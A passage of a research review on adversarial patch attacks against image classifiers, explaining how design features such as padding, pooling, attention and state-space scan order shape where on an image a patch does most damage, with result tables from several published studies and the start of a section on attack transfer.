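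A researcher could check whether a lopsided pattern comes from the photographs or from padding by mirroring every photograph. The pattern would switch sides if it came from the photographs and stay where it was if it came from padding. Alsallakh and colleagues found lopsided filters in ResNets trained at 224 pixels. Retraining at 225 pixels, which makes the padding even, greatly reduced the asymmetry and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%. The extra pixel also enlarges the final grid to 8 × 8, which may explain some of the gain.

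### Stride and downsampling

A layer with a stride of two moves its filter two pixels at a time, which halves the resolution. If the filter is three pixels wide, neighbouring positions overlap by one pixel. In one dimension, every second pixel therefore falls under two filter positions and the others fall under one. In two dimensions, each pixel falls under one, two or four positions, in a checkerboard-like pattern.

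Alsallakh and colleagues found this checkerboard in the path counts of ResNets. VGG-19's pooling windows don't overlap, and it had no checkerboard until the researchers widened the windows from two pixels to three. ResNet-50 halves the resolution five times, so its map could contain ripples that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels.

Most patches would hide the finest ripple in the checkerboard, which repeats every two pixels. A patch 10 or 50 pixels wide always covers a whole number of these cycles, so the ripple doesn't change the patch's total path count from one position to another. PatchMap's two-pixel grid would miss this ripple in any case. But a 10-pixel patch covers less than a third of a 32-pixel cycle, so a ripple of that size would make its path count vary with position. The checkerboard exists in networks with all weights set to 1, and it may be much weaker, or absent, in the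 success rates of patches on trained networks.

### Global average pooling

ResNet-50 ends by averaging the features over its 7 × 7 grid and passing the result to a linear layer, which computes the class scores. Because that layer is linear, scoring each position separately and then averaging the scores gives the same answer. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, writes the score of class *c* as the average of 49 local scores:

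$$z_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} z_{c,i}$$

This makes it possible to work out how many positions an attack must change. Let *m_i* be the margin at position *i*, the local score of the correct class minus that of some rival class, and let *m̄* be the average margin over the grid. The network prefers the correct class as long as *m̄* is positive. If a patch changes *k* positions and lowers the margin at each by *D* on average, the rival wins when

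$$k > \frac{49\,\bar m}{D}$$

If the margin is the same everywhere and the patch reverses it at each position it changes, then *D* = 2*m̄* and the patch needs 25 positions, a bare majority. If the patch lowers the margin by ten times *m̄* at each position, it needs five, and at fifty times *m̄* it needs only one. A single extreme value can dominate an average, so a small patch can succeed by producing very strong evidence in a few places.

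Each cell in the grid corresponds to roughly 32 × 32 pixels of the image. A 50-pixel patch overlaps four to nine cells, depending on alignment, and a 10-pixel patch overlaps one, two or four. If a patch affected only the cells it overlaps, the 50-pixel patch would have to lower the local margins by 5 to 12 times *m̄*, and the 10-pixel patch by 12 to 49 times. A smaller reduction is enough in practice, because receptive fields overlap and a patch also changes the surrounding cells.

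Pooling gives all 49 positions equal weight, so it doesn't favour the centre of the frame, but it does favour positions on the object. Suppose the local margin is 10 on a dog and 1 on the grass around it, and a patch can push the margin to −20 in either place. The patch would lower the margin by 30 on the dog but only 21 on the grass, so the map's hot-spot would be on the dog, wherever the dog was.

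Karjauv also decomposes an actual targeted attack in this way. The attack changes pixels across the whole image over 20 steps to make a standard classifier label the image "sombrero". The top class switches to "sombrero" at one grid position after another, until those positions outweigh the rest in the average. This usefully demonstrates the mechanism, but it covers a single image and doesn't involve a patch. Karjauv attributes the attack's success to flipping enough positions, and by the formula above, "enough" can mean anything from one position to nearly all of them.

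The local scores also differ between architectures that use the same pooling. On grid cells that overlap the object, Karjauv found that ResNet-50 predicted the correct class 34% of the time and a Swin Transformer 75%. Swin also predicted the correct class in at least one background cell on 89% of images, compared with 35% for ResNet-50. When Karjauv masked the object, Swin's figure fell from 89% to 36%, while ResNet-50's fell from 35% to 29%. Much of the evidence in Swin's background cells therefore seems to come from the object through attention. A patch over the object could remove that evidence from the whole grid, so the final grid doesn't reliably show where a patch would do the most damage on Swin.

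Even the last few layers can change where a network looks vulnerable. Karjauv trained one ResNet-18 with a linear final layer and another with a three-layer network in its place. Their accuracies were almost the same, at 70.5% and 71.4%, but the share of object cells with the correct class was 53% in the first and 16% in the second. The equation is also exact only for a linear final layer after average pooling. Many vision transformers, including the original ViT, instead make their prediction from an extra "class token" that gathers information from the other tokens.

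### Tokens and the 16-pixel grid

A vision transformer with 16-pixel tiles turns a 224-pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. A patch touches more or fewer of these tokens depending on how it lines up with the tiles.

A 10-pixel patch fits inside one tile horizontally if its left edge is 0 to 6 pixels from the tile's left edge, which is seven of the 16 possible offsets. At the other nine, the patch crosses into the next tile. The same applies vertically. A 50-pixel patch spans four tiles in each direction at 15 of the 16 offsets and five at the last one. The following shares count all 256 combinations of horizontal and vertical offset.

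| Patch | Tokens touched | Share of alignments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1 | 49/256 = 19% |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | 126/256 = 49% |
| 10 × 10 | 4 | 81/256 = 32% |
| 50 × 50 | 16 | 225/256 = 88% |
| 50 × 50 | 20 | 30/256 = 12% |
| 50 × 50 | 25 | 1/256 = 0.4% |

Moving the small patch by a few pixels can change the number of tokens it affects by a factor of four. The large patch nearly always touches 16 tokens, though the number it covers completely ranges from four to nine.

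The network computes each token from the pixels of its own tile, using the same weights for every tile. A patch that moves exactly 16 pixels therefore contributes the same thing to the next tile as it did to the last. Only the surrounding photograph and the position signal that the network adds to each token change. Averaged over many photographs, the map should contain a component that depends only on the patch's offset within a tile and so repeats every 16 pixels horizontally and vertically.

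Too coarse a grid would hide or disguise this ripple. A sweep in steps of 16 pixels would show no ripple, because the patch would line up with the tokens in the same way at every position. The overall success rate would also depend on where the sweep started, because a 10-pixel patch could touch one token at every position from one starting point and four at every position from another. Steps of eight pixels would sample two alignments in each direction.

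A step of 15 pixels is more likely to mislead. Each step shifts the alignment by one pixel, so the pattern takes 16 steps, or 240 pixels, to repeat. That is slightly more than the width of the image, so the pattern would look like one broad rise and fall, which a researcher could easily mistake for a hot-spot.

The design doesn't determine which alignment does the most damage. A 10-by-10-pixel patch inside one tile controls 39% of that token's pixels, whereas one centred where four tiles meet controls about 10% of each token's pixels. Whether controlling much of one token does more damage than controlling a little of four depends on what the later layers do with them.

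### How one token can attract all the attention

In an attention layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value, which are three lists of numbers. To update token *i*, the layer compares its query *q_i* with every key *k_j* and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of the lists. The layer then takes the average of the values, using these weights.

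The exponential allows one token to dominate. Suppose there are 197 tokens (196 tiles and a class token) and, for some query, all keys but one have the same score. If the remaining key has a lead of zero, it receives 0.5% of the attention. With a lead of 5.3 it receives half, and with a lead of 9.9 it receives 99%.

To take over the layer, an attacker has to achieve this for nearly all queries with the same key. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains when this is possible. If queries and keys are mixed together, moving a key toward some queries moves it away from others. But if the queries form one cluster and the keys form another some distance away, all the queries lie in roughly the same direction from any key. Moving one key in that direction raises its score with every query.

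The test used a simplified attention layer with random inputs, where the attacker could change only one token. The attacker's goal was to make at least 95% of queries place at least 99% of their attention on that token. The change needed shrank as the layer's weights grew, as the lists of tokens got longer and as the average input moved further from zero. Trained transformers tend to have all three properties. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard medium-sized vision transformer, the largest singular value of the combined query and key weights (how much they can amplify a signal) was 0.8 before training and 61 after it.

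Ordinary attacks largely fail to exploit this weakness. In the layers that Lovisotto and colleagues examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. An attack that follows the gradient therefore treats the attention weights as almost fixed. Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term that directly rewards high scores between the patch's key and the queries.

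The main test used a 16 × 16 patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images, optimised separately for each image. The patch covered exactly one token, or 0.5% of the picture. The new attack cut ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 0.1%. The standard attack cut it to 13.5%, or to 3.1% with momentum, a common improvement that smooths the steps, so the new term accounts for only part of the drop. ResNet-50, which has no attention to attack, fell from 80.6% to 49.0% under the standard attack. On DeiT-B, a transformer of the same size as ViT-B but with a different training recipe, the best version of the new attack reduced accuracy to 13.1%, compared with 16.8% for the standard attack with momentum.

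The best evidence for the mechanism comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional backbone into a transformer. Attention-Fool reduced the average precision of one version from 54.4 to 2.1 by placing a 64-pixel patch, covering less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left. When Lovisotto and colleagues replaced the single targeted token with its clean counterpart, the score recovered to 48.9, which shows that almost all of the damage had passed through that token.

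Smaller patches were much less effective. A 10-pixel patch lined up with the corner of the tile reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 22%, and an 8-pixel patch reduced it to 50%. The share of a token that the patch controls clearly matters, which gives some reason to expect the 16-pixel ripple. But all these patches stayed inside one tile, so the results don't show how effective a patch is when it straddles several tiles.

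Full attention should produce a fairly flat map, apart from the ripple and the effect of the object, because every token can reach every other in the first layer. Windowed attention lets a token reach only the others in its window. The first layers of a standard Swin use windows 28 pixels wide, so a patch that crosses a window border touches two or four windows, and the map might repeat every 28 pixels. Swin also shifts its windows between layers, which would blur the pattern, perhaps completely.

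### Scan order in state space models

At each step of its scan, a state space model multiplies its state *h* by one set of numbers and adds the new token:

$$h_t = \bar A h_{t-1} + \bar B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

The influence of token *s* on its own output and on each later output *t* is proportional to *Ā* to the power *t* − *s*. If we treat *Ā* as a single number *a* between 0 and 1 and assume that the network averages its outputs, the earliest tokens in a single scan influence the most outputs. The map would therefore be higher at the start of the scan, usually the top left.

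Vision Mamba scans the tokens both forwards and backwards. With *L* tokens, the total influence of token *s* is then proportional to

$$\frac{(1-a^{L-s+1}) + (1-a^{s})}{1-a}$$

This influence is highest for tokens in the middle of the sequence, and the width of the peak depends on how quickly the state fades. With 196 tokens and *a* = 0.9, the first token has 55% of the influence of a middle token and the last token in the first row has 89%, so only the top and bottom rows would look different. With *a* = 0.99, those figures are 69% and 77%, so influence would rise gradually toward the middle rows.

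VMamba, a related design, scans along columns as well as rows. The column scans favour the middle columns in the same way, so together the two sets of scans would make the centre of the frame most influential. This is only a sketch, because these models compute *B̄*, *C* and the rate of fading from the input, and they stack many layers.

In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, Du, Li and Xu (2024) found that patch attacks on VMamba did more damage near the centre of the image. They suggest that this is because the scans end there. But a scan along rows or columns ends at an edge and passes the centre about halfway through. The fading state is a better argument for a central weakness, though Du and colleagues tested neither explanation. They could have done so by retraining the model with a different scan order and mapping its vulnerability again.

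### The photographs as a rival explanation

A central hot-spot may have little to do with any of these mechanisms. A patch in the middle often covers the photograph's subject. The usual preparation of ImageNet photographs makes this more likely, because it resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224 × 224. Any competent network relies on the subject, so very different networks could have similar central hot-spots without sharing a design weakness.

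The centring of subjects in photographs can also affect the network's weights. If nearly all training photographs have their subject in the middle, a network that can detect position may learn to rely less on the borders. Moving the subjects in the test photographs then wouldn't completely remove the central hot-spot, even though centred photographs caused it. To rule out this effect of training, a researcher would have to train a network on photographs with subjects spread evenly across the frame.

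Another check is to compare maps of several networks on the same photographs. If the photographs alone explained the pattern, every competent network should be weaker in the centre than in the corner. Lovisotto and colleagues repeated their one-token attack with the patch in the middle of the image. The accuracies for ResNet-50 are from the standard attack with momentum, and those for the transformers are from the same attack with an added attention term that targets the class token.

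| Network | Clean | Patch in top left corner | Patch in centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | 31.1% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 13.1% | 11.7% |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0% | 40.6% | 45.9% |

Moving the patch from the corner to the centre lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by another 18 percentage points but made little difference to the transformers. The two ViT-B rows are weak evidence, because the corner patch had already reduced accuracy almost to zero. The DeiT-B rows are more informative. Both versions' accuracy could have fallen much further, but moving the patch lowered one by only 1.4 points and slightly raised the other.

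The position of the objects alone can't easily explain this, since every network was tested on the same kind of photographs. The result fits the idea that a convolutional network limits how far the influence of a corner patch spreads, while attention lets it spread across the whole image. But two positions are too few to map where a network is vulnerable, and the patches were optimised separately for each image and position, whereas PatchMap used fixed patches. ResNet-50 and DeiT-B also differ in their training recipes, which could explain some of the difference.

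## Do different families fail differently when each is attacked directly?

Lovisotto and colleagues tried two patch positions on networks with different training recipes. Gu, Tresp and Qin, in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2022), tried all 196 positions on the 14 × 14 token grid and compared networks trained with the same recipe. They also optimised each patch on the network it was meant to fool, so a network couldn't appear robust just because a patch made for another network failed to transfer.

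### Matched pairs of ResNets and transformers

Gu and colleagues paired ResNet-50 with DeiT-Small (DeiT-S) and ResNet-18 with DeiT-Tiny (DeiT-Ti), and trained all four on ImageNet with DeiT's recipe. The larger pair is well matched. ResNet-50 has 25 million weights and a clean accuracy of 78.8%, while DeiT-S has 22 million and 79.9%. The smaller pair is less well matched, because ResNet-18 has more than twice as many weights as DeiT-Ti and is about three percentage points less accurate.

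They damaged the photographs in two ways, both in 16-pixel squares aligned with DeiT's tokens. In one test, they applied natural corruptions such as noise and blur to randomly chosen squares, at the highest standard severity. In the other, they let an attacker choose the pixel values freely, using up to 10,000 gradient steps. The table gives the untargeted attack success rate (ASR) on images that both networks in a pair classify correctly.

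| Network | 32 corrupted squares | 96 corrupted | All 196 corrupted | 1 adversarial square | 2 adversarial | 4 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 18.2% | 49.8% | 30.6% | 59.3% | 87.2% |
| DeiT-S | 1.8% | 7.4% | 38.9% | 61.5% | 95.4% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.8% | 31.6% | 61.3% | 39.4% | 73.8% | 96.1% |
| DeiT-Ti | 6.4% | 14.6% | 55.9% | 63.3% | 95.8% | 100% |

DeiT-S fails less than half as often as ResNet-50 when about half of the picture is corrupted, but twice as often when one adversarial square is added. Targeted attacks with the square also succeed more often against DeiT-S (24.9% of images) than against ResNet-50 (7.4%).

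Gu and colleagues explain both results by attention, which can ignore a noisy token but which an attacker can also draw to a chosen token. To check this, they used the gradient to measure how much of each network's sensitivity to the image fell inside the adversarial square, which covers 0.5% of the picture. The square accounted for 0.4% of the total gradient on ResNet-50, roughly in proportion to its area, and 2.0% on DeiT-S.

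Their tests on other designs are better evidence for the explanation. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into tiles as a transformer does, but it has no attention and mixes the tiles with learned weights that don't depend on the image. One adversarial square fooled it on 31.4% of images, about the same rate as for ResNet-50. LeViT, which combines convolutions with attention, fell between the two families. The Swin Transformer, whose attention stays inside small windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. The weakness therefore seems to come from attention across the whole image rather than from transformers in general. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) likewise reports that ResNets and MLP-Mixer consistently did better than transformers when the attacker controlled whole tokens.

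The size of the gap depends partly on the token grid. When Gu and colleagues let the patch sit anywhere, so that it could straddle several tokens, the ASR against DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. ResNet-50 doesn't divide images into 16-pixel tokens, so its ASR of 30.6% should change little. If so, the gap between the two networks shrinks from 31 points to 17, and aligning the patch with DeiT's tokens accounts for nearly half of the original gap.

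### Where the patches worked

Gu and colleagues also published the ASR at every grid position. Grouping their values by distance from the edge gives the following averages.

| Part of the 14 × 14 grid | Positions | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost ring | 52 | 32% | 64% |
| Between the ring and the centre | 108 | 39% | 58% |
| Central 6 × 6 block | 36 | 52% | 63% |

The attack success rate on ResNet-18 is 17% to 22% in the four corners of the image and reaches 60% near the middle. On DeiT-Ti it varies much less with position, from 69% to 75% in the corners to slightly higher in the centre. An appendix to the preprint of *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) shows the same contrast between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S.

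Individual cells are less reliable than these averages because each cell covers only 100 attacks, whereas Gu and colleagues averaged each headline rate over 19,600 (100 images at each of 196 positions). A single cell could easily be off by ten points, so the small bumps on the DeiT-Ti map may be noise.

ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle, so Gu and colleagues repeated the test on selected images. ResNet-18's hot-spot stayed in the centre when they attacked it on photographs with objects in the corners, and DeiT-Ti's map stayed even on photographs with strongly centred objects. They conclude that the ResNet pattern comes from the architecture, perhaps because central pixels can affect more of the network's units.

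This is the best positional experiment in the literature covered here, and it rules out the test photographs as the main cause. It doesn't fully rule out centred training photographs, whose effect could persist when the subject moves. But DeiT-Ti was trained on the same photographs with the same recipe and developed no central weakness, so centred training photographs could contribute only in combination with something in the ResNet's design.

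The ResNet-18 map also has higher values on the left half of the published grid, which averages 42% against 37% on the right, while the top and bottom halves have equal averages. The uneven padding in ResNets should produce higher values toward both the left and the top, but the map shows them only on the left. With 100 photographs per position, the difference could also be due to chance.

### Signs of the token grid

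A transformer should respond similarly to a patch that moves by exactly one tile. Gu and colleagues also tested this by optimising a patch at one position, shifting it without changing its pattern, and counting how often it still worked.

| Network | Shifted 1 pixel | Shifted 16 pixels | Shifted 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.06% | 0.31% | 0.48% |
| DeiT-S | 0.27% | 8.43% | 4.26% |
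| ResNet-18 | 0.22% | 0.46% | 0.56% |
| DeiT-Ti | 2.54% | 29.15% | 18.19% |

These figures are for shifts along one axis, and shifts along the other give similar results. On DeiT-Ti, a patch shifted by a whole tile is more than ten times as likely to work as one shifted by a single pixel. On the ResNets, almost any shift ruins the patch. A map made with such a patch would show isolated spikes on a ResNet and a regular lattice on DeiT. Pintor and colleagues moved the PatchMap patches around during optimisation, so those patches still work when shifted. Any lattice in a PatchMap of DeiT would therefore probably be much fainter.

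Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, summed the gradients for 1,000 photographs, and separately for 1,000 images of random noise, on a range of open-source models. In vision transformers, pixels at the centre of each tile had larger summed gradients than pixels at its edge. They then tested backdoored networks, in which an attacker has tampered with the training data so that a small mark triggers a chosen label. In ten trials with different tiles, a white square trigger always worked better at a tile's centre than at its edge.

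A backdoor is a weakness that someone plants during training, so its success rates don't carry over to ordinary patches. The gradient maps are more relevant, although they describe the effect of tiny changes rather than the large ones a patch makes. Together with the results from shifted patches, they give evidence for the 16-pixel ripple in a transformer's map, which would otherwise be only a prediction from its design.

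### How density and strength reverse the ranking

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also found in *Patch-Fool* that a fully adversarial square does more damage to DeiT than to ResNets, but that ResNets do worse under some variations of the attack.

Patch-Fool first chooses which token to attack. It adds up the attention that each token receives from all the others in the fifth layer and picks the token with the highest total, *p*. It then changes that token's pixels to increase the following objective:

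$$J = J_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{l} \sum_{h,i} a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

Here *J*_CE is the ordinary classification loss. The second term is the attention that every token *i* gives to the attacked token, summed over all layers *l* and all heads *h*, which are parallel attention computations. The weight α is 0.002. When the two terms would push the pixels in conflicting directions, the program adjusts the step to remove the conflict.

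The attention term strengthens the attack only with this adjustment. With one square under attack, the classification loss alone cut DeiT-B's accuracy to 22.1%. Adding the attention term without the adjustment made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.5%, while adding it with the adjustment cut accuracy to 19.0%. Most of the damage therefore doesn't depend on the attention term. The ranking doesn't depend on it either, since with the classification loss alone and a randomly chosen square, DeiT-S classified 7.4% of images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 31.6% correctly.

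Fu and colleagues next limited how many pixels the attacker could change inside the square. They report the limit as a share of the whole image, but the table shows it as a number of pixels out of the 256 in the square.

| Pixels changed in one square | DeiT-S accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| about 25 | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| about 50 | 59.7% | 49.0% |
| about 150 | 26.8% | 30.7% |
| about 200 | 16.6% | 26.5% |
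| about 250 | 7.9% | 24.0% |

DeiT-S is more robust than ResNet-50 until the attacker controls between a fifth and three-fifths of the square. Which network is more robust also depends on how much each pixel in the square may change. When the limit is 8/255 of the pixel's range, DeiT-S keeps 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 51.2%. At 128/255, DeiT-S keeps 14.5% and ResNet-50 keeps 24.6%.

Spreading the same number of pixels across the image also reverses which model is more vulnerable. When about 250 pixels are packed into one square, DeiT-S keeps 7.9% accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 24.0%. When the attacker can place them anywhere, accuracy falls to 3.6% for DeiT-S and 0.2% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's final averaging may explain this, since scattered pixels can lower the margin at many grid positions at once, but Fu and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

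The two studies disagree about which model is more vulnerable to weak attacks. Gu and colleagues changed pixels in one square by at most 8/255 and fooled their ResNet-50 on only 2.9% of images and DeiT-S on 4.1%, so DeiT was slightly weaker. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, ResNet-50 lost about a third of its correct answers under the same limit, assuming the usual clean accuracy of about 76%, and DeiT-S was clearly stronger. Fu and colleagues attacked the official checkpoints, whose training recipes differ, and when attacking ResNet-50, they chose the square's position to do the most damage. Either factor could contribute to the disagreement, as could the attacks themselves. The ranking under weak attacks is therefore uncertain, but a full-strength square hurt DeiT more in both studies.

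*Patch-Fool* compares ways of choosing the square to attack, though it has no vulnerability maps. Picking the square with the highest gradient instead of a random one lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 31.6% to 24.0% and ResNet-152's from 32.1% to 22.6%. For DeiT-B, the best selection rule lowered accuracy only from 24.8% to 22.1%. DeiT-B's accuracy could have dropped nearly as far as ResNet-50's, so this supports the finding that position matters less with full attention. The support is indirect because a poor selection rule would also produce a small drop.

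### Windowed attention and state space models

Du and colleagues used Patch-Fool to compare transformers with VMamba, the state space model whose central weakness the previous section discussed. They attacked one to four randomly chosen squares in each of 2,500 ImageNet images. The ASR in the table follows from the clean and attacked accuracies, assuming the attack never corrects a wrong answer.

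| Network | Clean accuracy | One square attacked | ASR with one square | Four squares attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 12.2% | 84% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 81.9% | 25.4% | 69% | 0.0% |
| Swin-B | 84.5% | 43.7% | 48% | 2.2% |
| VMamba-B | 83.7% | 59.7% | 29% | 10.2% |

The two networks with full attention, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B, again do worst, and Swin does much better than either. But those two differ by 13 points despite having essentially the same architecture, so the table also reflects differences in training.

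Du and colleagues did not include a convolutional network, but Fu and colleagues' result of 31.6% for ResNet-50 with a random square would place ResNet-50 between DeiT-B and Swin-B. The comparison is rough but informative, because the two studies' figures are close for both DeiT-B (24.8% and 25.4%) and DeiT-S (7.4% and 6.6%).

VMamba's lead may be smaller than it looks. Patch-Fool's second term needs attention weights, which VMamba doesn't have, and Du and colleagues don't explain in their main text what replaced them. They also attacked whole images while ignoring the gradient through Δ, a VMamba parameter that helps set how quickly the model's state fades. Ignoring that gradient lowered VMamba-B's accuracy under attack from 33.8% to 23.2%. They describe Δ as having a defensive effect, but the drop also shows that the standard attack was not close to the worst case. The same could be true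 of the patch attack.

For the positional test, Du and colleagues attacked each of the 196 squares in turn on 500 images, using the smallest VMamba and Swin networks, VMamba-T and Swin-T. VMamba-T's accuracy dipped when the attacked square was near the centre of the picture. Swin-T's accuracy rose and fell sharply from one position to the next, with no comparable central dip. Centred subjects in the photographs can't easily explain the difference alone, because they should have affected both networks.

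The 28-pixel windows in Swin's first layers may partly explain its jagged map, because a 16-pixel square that moves in 16-pixel steps mostly alternates between lying inside one window and crossing into the next. Nobody seems to have checked this. Moving the square in four-pixel steps, the width of Swin's tokens, would show whether the pattern follows the windows.

The corner-object test that Gu and colleagues ran on ResNet-18 was not run on VMamba or Swin. So VMamba-T's central dip could still depend on where the subjects are in the images, if VMamba relies on subject location more than Swin does.

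### Newer backbones

The positional experiments date from 2021 to 2024, and many current systems use other backbones. Researchers have attacked several of these backbones directly, but rarely with local patches.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) compared ConvNeXt, VMamba, Swin, ViT and MambaVision, which combines state space and attention layers. Its adversarial attacks changed the whole image, and its local tests only blanked out parts of it. Still, the local results suggest that ResNet-50 should not be treated as a typical convolutional network. Blanking a random 20% of the image's squares reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 97% to 40%, but reduced that of ConvNeXt-T, the smallest ConvNeXt in the comparison, only from 97% to 95%. ConvNeXt has a newer design and a newer training recipe, and either could account for the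 difference.

*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) studies detectors of AI-generated images that use frozen DINOv2, CLIP and Swin networks as backbones. DINOv2 is a transformer trained without labels. Even PGD, a standard white-box attack on whole images, succeeded at most 62% of the time against the DINOv2 detector, which the paper attributes to the stability of DINOv2's features. The results don't show how DINOv2 would respond to a patch. Its resistance to PGD may not carry over, since the earlier findings on density showed that DeiT did well against weak, scattered changes and badly against a concentrated one.

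*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) compares patch placements across families. It tests 64-pixel patches on DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, ViT and Swin, and finds that positions chosen with Grad-CAM work better than central or random ones. As with PatchMap's segmentation rule, this placement could strengthen attacks on all four networks even if they are weak in different places. The attack is also described as black-box, so it is uncertain how closely each patch was fitted to its target. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports a 65% success rate against DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, but the patches were designed for convolutional detectors, so this measures transfer.

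A limited search of 2025 and 2026 preprints found no map of direct patch attacks on ConvNeXt, DINOv2, DINOv3 or SigLIP (a relative of CLIP), and no newer map comparing model families position by position. Such work may exist, but the older studies remain the main evidence.

### What a single network would have got wrong

A researcher who mapped only a ResNet would have reported that patches work best in the centre, and could have used Gu and colleagues' corner-object photographs to argue that this doesn't depend on the subject being in the centre of the photograph. The finding would hold for that network but not for vision models in general, because moving the patch from the outer ring to the central block adds 20 points to the ASR on ResNet-18 and changes it by less than one point on DeiT-Ti. Using the ResNet map to decide which part of the image to protect would leave most of DeiT's weak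 positions exposed. The researcher would also have put the ASR of one token-sized patch at about 31%, half the rate for a transformer of similar size and training.

Starting with DeiT would have led to different mistakes. Position would have seemed to matter little except for alignment with the tokens, and the central weakness of ResNets and VMamba would have gone unnoticed. The attack's high success rate would have looked like a weakness of transformers in general, though Swin largely avoids it.

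The three main studies report success rates or accuracies under local attack for around 20 checkpoints, but full positional maps exist for only six networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S from Gu and colleagues, and VMamba-T and Swin-T from Du and colleagues. Each study used its own attack and images, so maps can be compared like for like only within a study, and only Gu and colleagues matched the training of the networks they compared.

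All six maps also differ from PatchMap because they show how well an attacker can do at each position with a patch made for that position, while PatchMap shows how well one fixed patch does as it moves. A network could therefore have an even map when the patch is remade for each position and still have strong hot-spots for a fixed patch. Kimhi and colleagues ask in their preprint how vulnerability varies with architecture, and that question is still open for fixed patches.

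## Does an attack made on one network work on others, and what follows if it fails?

Gu and colleagues made new patches for every network they attacked, which is a fair way to compare networks but takes a lot of work. Making an attack once, on a source network, and trying it on several target networks takes much less. Researchers often take a successful transfer as evidence that a weakness is general, and within limits this inference is usually sound. They also often take a failed transfer as evidence that two networks have different weaknesses, but this is usually a mistake.

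### Why attacks transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, trace transfer to three quantities. Two of them come from treating the target's loss as a straight line near the image. If the attacker moves the image a distance ε along the source's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} \approx \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}\| \cos\theta$$

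where θ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. The length of the target's gradient measures how sensitive the target is to small changes in general. The cosine is the share of a direct attack's effect that survives the transfer, since a direct attack has θ = 0. A colour image 224 pixels wide contains 150,528 numbers, and in that many dimensions two unrelated gradients would typically have a cosine of about 0.003, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore be far above chance, yet it would give the attacker only a tenth of the direct effect.

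The third quantity is the roughness of the source's loss. If the loss is rough, an attack can reach a small local maximum that exists only in that one trained network, and may then fail even on the same kind of classifier trained on different data. A smoother loss leads the attack toward larger features, which other networks are more likely to share. Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, all much smaller problems than ImageNet, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression to neural networks.

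Gradients probably align because networks learn similar things from the same data. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the view that different networks rely on the same "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse. If a faint texture is common in ImageNet's dog pictures, two networks may both learn to use it, and an attacker who adds it to a picture of a cup may fool both. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) argues that a perturbation is more likely to transfer when source and target use similar features, but that some perturbations exploit features specific to the source.

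The formula is unreliable for patches, because a patch can turn a black pixel white and the loss isn't linear over a change that large. The argument about shared features doesn't depend on changes being small, so it applies to patches too.

### How to read a transfer matrix

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that would fool a network on most images. Their program goes through 10,000 training images. Whenever the current pattern doesn't fool the network on an image, it finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image across the network's decision boundary, adds that change to the pattern, and trims the total so that no pixel changes by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale.

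They made one pattern for each of six networks and tried it on the other five. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of ImageNet validation images whose predicted label changes. Unlike the ASR, it includes images that the network already got wrong without the pattern.

| Pattern made on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-F | CaffeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 63.4% | 55.8% |
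| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% | 78.9% | 46.2% | 43.8% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 93.7% | 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 74.0% | 93.3% |

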